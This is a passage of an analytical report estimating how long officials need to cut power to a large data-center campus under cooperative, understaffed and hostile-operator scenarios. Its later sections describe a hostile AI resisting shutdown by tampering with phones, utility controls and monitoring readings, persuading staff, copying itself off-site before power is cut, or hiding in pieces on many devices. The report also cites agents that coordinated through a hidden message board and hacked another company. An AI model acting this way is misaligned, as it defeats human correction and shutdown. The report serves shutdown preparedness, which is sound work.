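The utility can usually disconnect its feeds while other crews are still on the road. The batteries only run down for good once both the grid supply and the generators are off. The time to load off, *T*, is therefore:

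T = D + max(U, M + A + B) + R + V

- *D* is the decision, from the first alarm to the order
- *U* is the time the utility takes to disconnect every feed
- *M* is mobilization and travel for the people who will work on site
- *A* is access, from the gate to the equipment
- *B* is the work in the buildings, mainly stopping the generators
- *R* is how long the batteries last after that
- *V* is verification that no computer still has power

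The term "max" means the larger of the two values in the parentheses. For *N* similar buildings, *c* crews and *t* minutes per building, the building work is:

B = ⌈N/c⌉ × t

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With eight buildings, two crews and 30 minutes per building, each crew does four buildings, which takes 120 minutes. Three crews would need 90 minutes and four would need 60. Adding a fifth, sixth or seventh crew saves no time in this formula, because at least one crew still has to do a second building. In practice a spare crew could help another one, so the time would fall more gradually as crews are added.

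The Strasbourg fire offers a rough check, though a weak one, since several of the inputs below come from the same fire. The decision there took 17 minutes, the utility's disconnection 58 and the batteries an estimated 20, for a total of 95 minutes. By that total, the load would have been off 20 minutes before the earlier of the two end times that BEA-RI gives and 78 minutes before the later one. Verification, which the total leaves out, could explain some of the difference.

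### The inputs

The example is a 500 MW campus with eight similar buildings, diesel backup for the whole load, central UPS units and a single electric utility. In the table, "recorded" figures come from a real incident, "published" figures come from a manufacturer or another reference, and "assumed" figures are judgments with no measurement behind them. The low values are for four crews and the high values are for two, and these crew numbers are also assumptions.

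| Input | Operator cooperates | Qualified staff absent | Operator refuses entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (*D*) | 15–90 min | 15–90 min | 4–48 h | Recorded at the Strasbourg and Pangyo fires, rounded; assumed for a refusal |
| Utility disconnection (*U*) | 10–60 min | 10–60 min | 10–60 min | Low assumed; high recorded at Strasbourg, rounded |
| Mobilization and travel (*M*) | 0–30 min | 1–4 h | 4–24 h | Assumed |
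| Access (*A*) | 0–10 min | 15–60 min | 1–12 h | Assumed |
| Work per building (*t*) | 15–30 min | 30–60 min | 1–3 h | 15 min recorded at Strasbourg, rounded; the rest assumed |
| Batteries (*R*) | 2–20 min | 2–100 min | 2–100 min | 2 min published; 20 min estimated at Strasbourg; 100 min calculated from published runtimes at a tenth of the load |
| Verification (*V*) | 10–60 min | 20–120 min | 1–4 h | Assumed |

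The recorded figures come from fires at much smaller sites, so they are less reliable for a campus than the word "recorded" implies. A photograph in BEA-RI's report labels the two high-voltage substations at Strasbourg as 20 MW each. One building on the example campus would draw 62.5 MW, more than both substations combined. It would need 25 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, so 15 minutes is realistic only if an engineer can stop them in groups.

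The access figures are assumptions because the published accounts of crews held up at data center gates describe the delays without timing them.

### Three scenarios

If the operator cooperates and has power engineers on shift, the low values give:

15 + max(10, 0 + 0 + 2 × 15) + 2 + 10 = 57 minutes

With the high values, some of the engineers come in from home and two crews share the buildings:

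90 + max(60, 30 + 10 + 4 × 30) + 20 + 60 = 330 minutes, or 5.5 hours

In the second scenario, the operator agrees to the shutdown but nobody on site can safely carry it out. There might be only a guard and a few server technicians on a night shift, or the engineers might have left during an evacuation. Generator and UPS specialists have to come from contractors, and they take longer in each building because they don't know how it is wired. The total is 172 minutes with the low values and 850 with the high ones, or about 3 to 14 hours. An engineer who knows the site would save some of that time by guiding the specialists by phone.

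When the operator refuses entry, officials need a legal order that will survive a challenge, police to control the site, and specialists willing to work there. The total is then 12 to 102 hours (722 to 6,100 minutes). The low estimate of four hours for the decision would require a government that already had its legal powers and evidence in order. Even the high estimate of 48 hours could be too short, since no government is known to have issued such an order for a campus, and the Traben-Trarbach raid reportedly took five months to plan.

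Estimating when the campus is electrically safe requires adding the time to isolate, lock and test its machines. At 2 to 5 MW per central UPS unit, a 62.5 MW building has 13 to 32 of these units and 25 generators. If a crew of site staff takes three minutes per machine, a building with 38 machines takes about two hours. At eight minutes per machine, a building with 57 takes nearly eight hours. Outside specialists might need twice as long. The times per machine are assumptions, and the totals leave out most of the switchboards and cooling equipment. Four crews would do two buildings each and two crews would do four each, which adds 4 to 32 hours for site staff and 8 to 64 hours for outside specialists.

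| Scenario | Load off | Electrically safe |
|---|---|---|
| Operator cooperates | 1 to 5.5 hours | 5 to 37.5 hours |
| Qualified staff absent | 3 to 14 hours | 11 to 78 hours |
| Operator refuses entry | 12 to 102 hours | 20 to 166 hours |

The longest jobs, at 64 hours, would need several shifts. The batteries in this estimate are isolated but still charged. A damaged battery could keep crews away for another day or more.

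If the campus had small UPS units in the racks, each building would have more than 15,000 of them. At one minute per unit, a single crew would need about 260 hours per building to isolate them all. The campus could reach load off on the first day but not be electrically safe for weeks, unless its design let crews isolate whole rows at once.

A real shutdown would probably take between the low and high totals, because every step would have to go well to reach the low total, or badly to reach the high one. But delays tend to occur together. A storm that slows the utility's crew also slows the contractors, and an operator that hides its drawings will probably also contest the order. Any step could also take longer than its high value.

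### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows how much longer load off takes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay low.

| Input | Operator cooperates | Qualified staff absent | Operator refuses entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 75 min | 75 min | 44 h |
| Mobilization and travel | 30 min | 3 h | 20 h |
| Access | 10 min | 45 min | 11 h |
| Building work | 90 min | 3 h | 10 h |
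| Batteries | 18 min | 98 min | 98 min |
| Verification | 50 min | 100 min | 3 h |

If the operator refuses, the decision adds more uncertainty to the total time than any step on the site. It accounts for 44 of the 90 hours between the low and high totals, and no incident provides evidence of how long it would take. A planner could improve the estimate more by asking a judge or a government lawyer how long the order would take than by timing an electrician.

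With a cooperative operator, the total time depends most on the work at each building. Halving the number of crews adds 30 minutes to the best case, as does doubling the time per building. Together they add 90 minutes, because the effects multiply. The total also depends on the controls. If engineers had to disable every generator by hand, at an assumed three minutes each, a building would take 75 minutes and the high total would rise from 5.5 to 8.5 hours.

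The utility's speed has little effect on the total time. A 60-minute disconnection adds half an hour to the best cooperative case, because the building work takes only 30 minutes. In the other two scenarios, the utility finishes long before the crews in the buildings, so a faster utility would not cut the load any sooner.

### Remote disconnection and on-site generation

The full estimate is too long for a campus with no backup power, because the utility can shut it down by opening breakers from a control room. The formula then includes only the decision, the disconnection and the check, which gives 35 minutes with the low cooperative values and 3.5 hours with the high ones. Officials would still need the legal order, but the operator could not prevent the disconnection by refusing entry. At a campus with backup for only part of its load, the remote cut would stop the computers without backup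 almost immediately.

On-site generation removes most of this advantage, because the example campus would carry on with diesel.

Fuel limits how long a refusal can last. After the order, the crews in the third scenario need 7 to 48 hours to assemble, get in and work through the buildings, while published figures for stored diesel range from 12 to 96 hours. If the utility cut the feeds at once and police lawfully kept fuel tankers out, a site with 12 hours of diesel would lose power before a slow entry team had finished. The high estimate of the total time would fall from 102 hours to about 66. A site with redundant generators could last longer by running them in turn.

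A campus with its own gas plant has no such limit as long as gas keeps flowing through the pipeline. But the formula counts the plant as one building, however many computer halls it powers, so a willing plant operator could well shut down the campus sooner than crews who have to visit eight sets of diesel generators.

### Interference by a hostile AI

The scenarios assume that phones, doors and utility controls work normally. An AI system that was resisting a shutdown might try to disrupt them.

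RAND, an American research organization, has explored this kind of emergency in exercises where current and former officials and policy analysts play the US president's national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

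In all four runs, the players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown of the affected systems. Some thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the equipment. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, and asked for a separate, trusted means of communication. Smith and colleagues also report that players thought some steps, including isolating suspect data centers, were worth taking regardless of who was behind the attack.

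The exercise assumed these abilities to see how officials would respond, so it is not evidence that an AI system could do the same. It still helps identify the steps that depend on a working network. If the utility lost remote control, a crew would have to drive to the substation, which could raise *U* from 10 minutes to an hour. If officials couldn't trust a phone call, they would need to confirm the order in person or over a separate radio system, which would lengthen the decision. False readings on a monitoring screen would lengthen verification, and could be the most damaging kind of interference because people might leave before the shutdown is complete.

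Operating the equipment by hand on site avoids much of this. A trained person can operate a mechanical control without the internet, a metal key works when a card reader doesn't, and a handheld voltage detector gives a reading that doesn't pass through the site's computers. Paper drawings and a list of names help for the same reason. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends physical controls for rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure under human command as one way to keep such an emergency recoverable.

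But some equipment relies on electronics even for local control, and qualified people are scarce. Manual switching also puts the operator at risk of arc flash. Mechanical controls can't stop an AI system from persuading an employee to delay or sending a convincing message that cancels the order.

Gruetzemacher argues that automatic shutdown mechanisms should disconnect the system when they fail, so that tampering with one turns the system off. This would make sabotage less useful to an AI system trying to avoid shutdown. But an ordinary fault or a human attacker could then turn off a data center that hospitals depend on, so an operator would have good reason to resist this design at a site with many customers.

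### Several campuses at once

A government might have to shut down more than one campus. Gruetzemacher thinks an emergency that extended beyond one data center would be unlikely to involve only two or three, because an AI system that had spread at all would probably have spread widely.

The number of crews then becomes the main limit. Four crews that take 30 minutes per building finish an eight-building campus in an hour. Five such campuses would take them five hours of work and three hours of travel, assuming a 45-minute drive between campuses. The last campus would stop seven hours after the first, not counting the utility supply and the batteries.

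Twenty crews could shut down all five campuses in an hour, but a region may not have that many crews who can safely work on this equipment. Generator technicians also have other customers, including hospitals that would want their help during a widespread power emergency. Where operators cooperate, the obvious solution is to use each campus's own staff. If several companies refused at once, the authorities would have to decide which sites to shut down first, and that should probably depend more on what each site was running than on which was closest.

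Shutting down a campus abroad requires the host government's consent and its crews. Gruetzemacher sees the alternatives as international coordination or violating the other country's sovereignty. Time spent on diplomacy would count toward the decision term, which is already the least certain term.

### The 35-second halt

Software can stop an AI model much faster than cutting the power can. In November 2026 OpenAI said it could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of deciding to do so. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers, including those generating training material and those being evaluated. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it goes down itself.

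For a fair comparison, both times should be measured from the decision to shut down. The fastest physical shutdown in the three scenarios takes 42 minutes from that point, about 72 times as long as OpenAI's limit. A software halt also doesn't interrupt the lighting, the cooling or other customers' work, and the operator can easily reverse it. A cooperating operator that has such a system should use it first.

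Unlike cutting the power, a software halt does not bring the site to load off, because the machines are still on and could run something else. The system OpenAI describes is for its own research workloads, so a halt there would not stop a copy of a model on someone else's computers. The company also controls the switch, so an official who doubted its word could not independently confirm the halt from that system alone.

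Cutting the power, the slower route, would matter if the operator refused to use its software, the AI system had interfered with that software, or the dangerous job was running outside it. Some operators may have no such software. Cutting the power could also make sense after a successful halt, if officials wanted the machines to stay off for days while investigators worked out what had happened.

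Either kind of shutdown can start only after somebody notices the problem, and if that took months, the difference between 35 seconds and an hour would hardly matter. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before they hacked another company, Hugging Face, and had left one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only its riskiest workloads. It has since expanded that monitoring and designed it to escalate possible problems automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, lists isolated test environments and close monitoring of models in internal use among the company's defenses.

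### What preparation can shorten

Legal preparation would help most against an unwilling operator. A statute that already named the person who could order a shutdown, the evidence required and the court that would review it could remove much of the 4 to 48 hours for the decision. Officials could also send the crews before the order was ready and hold them outside the gate. If travel and legal work overlapped completely in the refusal scenario, the low total would fall from 12 hours to 8 and the high one from 102 to 78. If the order never came, officials would lose little except the crews' time.

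Mobilization takes one to four hours when the site has no qualified staff. Contracts that keep generator and UPS specialists on call would shorten this, but the guards would need the specialists' names and passes on file, or the specialists would lose the same time at the gate.

To shorten the work at the buildings, operators can install controls that stop a whole group of generators from a safe place, and train enough people for each building to have its own crew. On the example campus, going from two crews to eight would cut the time for this work from 120 minutes to 30. It would save less time if all eight crews had to wait for one engineer who knows the passwords.

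If officials know in advance how long the batteries last, they can estimate when the equipment should lose power and suspect a missed source if it keeps running, though the wait is no shorter. A current list of every feed, generator and UPS shortens verification because crews can only check the sources they know about.

Concern for other users also slows the decision. BEA-RI warns that cutting the power can take a long time if the operator has not prepared its buildings and computer systems for it. An official who already knows that the local hospital's records will move to another site can sign an order sooner than one who has to find out first.

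Drills can improve every term. Sobel's NC12 would have required them. BEA-RI recommends them and considers the fire service's regular participation especially useful at sites that keep expanding. To practice without cutting power, crews can receive a practice order over the real channel, drive to the site, pass the gate and walk to the right equipment while someone records the times. Engineers can test the switching during planned maintenance, one building at a time.

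Such a drill would replace most of the assumed figures for a cooperating operator with measured ones, and would probably also reveal a few expired access cards. It can't show how long a hostile operator would hold out, and staff who know a drill is coming will be quicker than an unwarned night shift.

### Work that has already moved

Cutting the power to a campus does not stop work that has moved to another site. The software that large operators use to move jobs between sites might restart a job elsewhere as soon as its first site lost power. An order to stop an AI system would therefore have to cover its copies and saved checkpoints too.

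An AI system might also copy itself elsewhere before the power is cut. If its files took up two terabytes, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send them in about 27 minutes. The file size and connection speed are assumptions, and a good security team would try to block or notice the transfer. But even the fastest physical shutdown takes 42 minutes after the decision, so officials who feared an escape would want the network connections cut well before the generators stopped.

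Gruetzemacher considers a harder case, in which an AI system hides its files in pieces on many ordinary devices and restarts when the restrictions end. If the authorities restored power before removing the threat, they would then have to start over. If investigators found a copy already running at another campus, the authorities would need a new order, more crews and more travel time, while people at the first site kept the power off.
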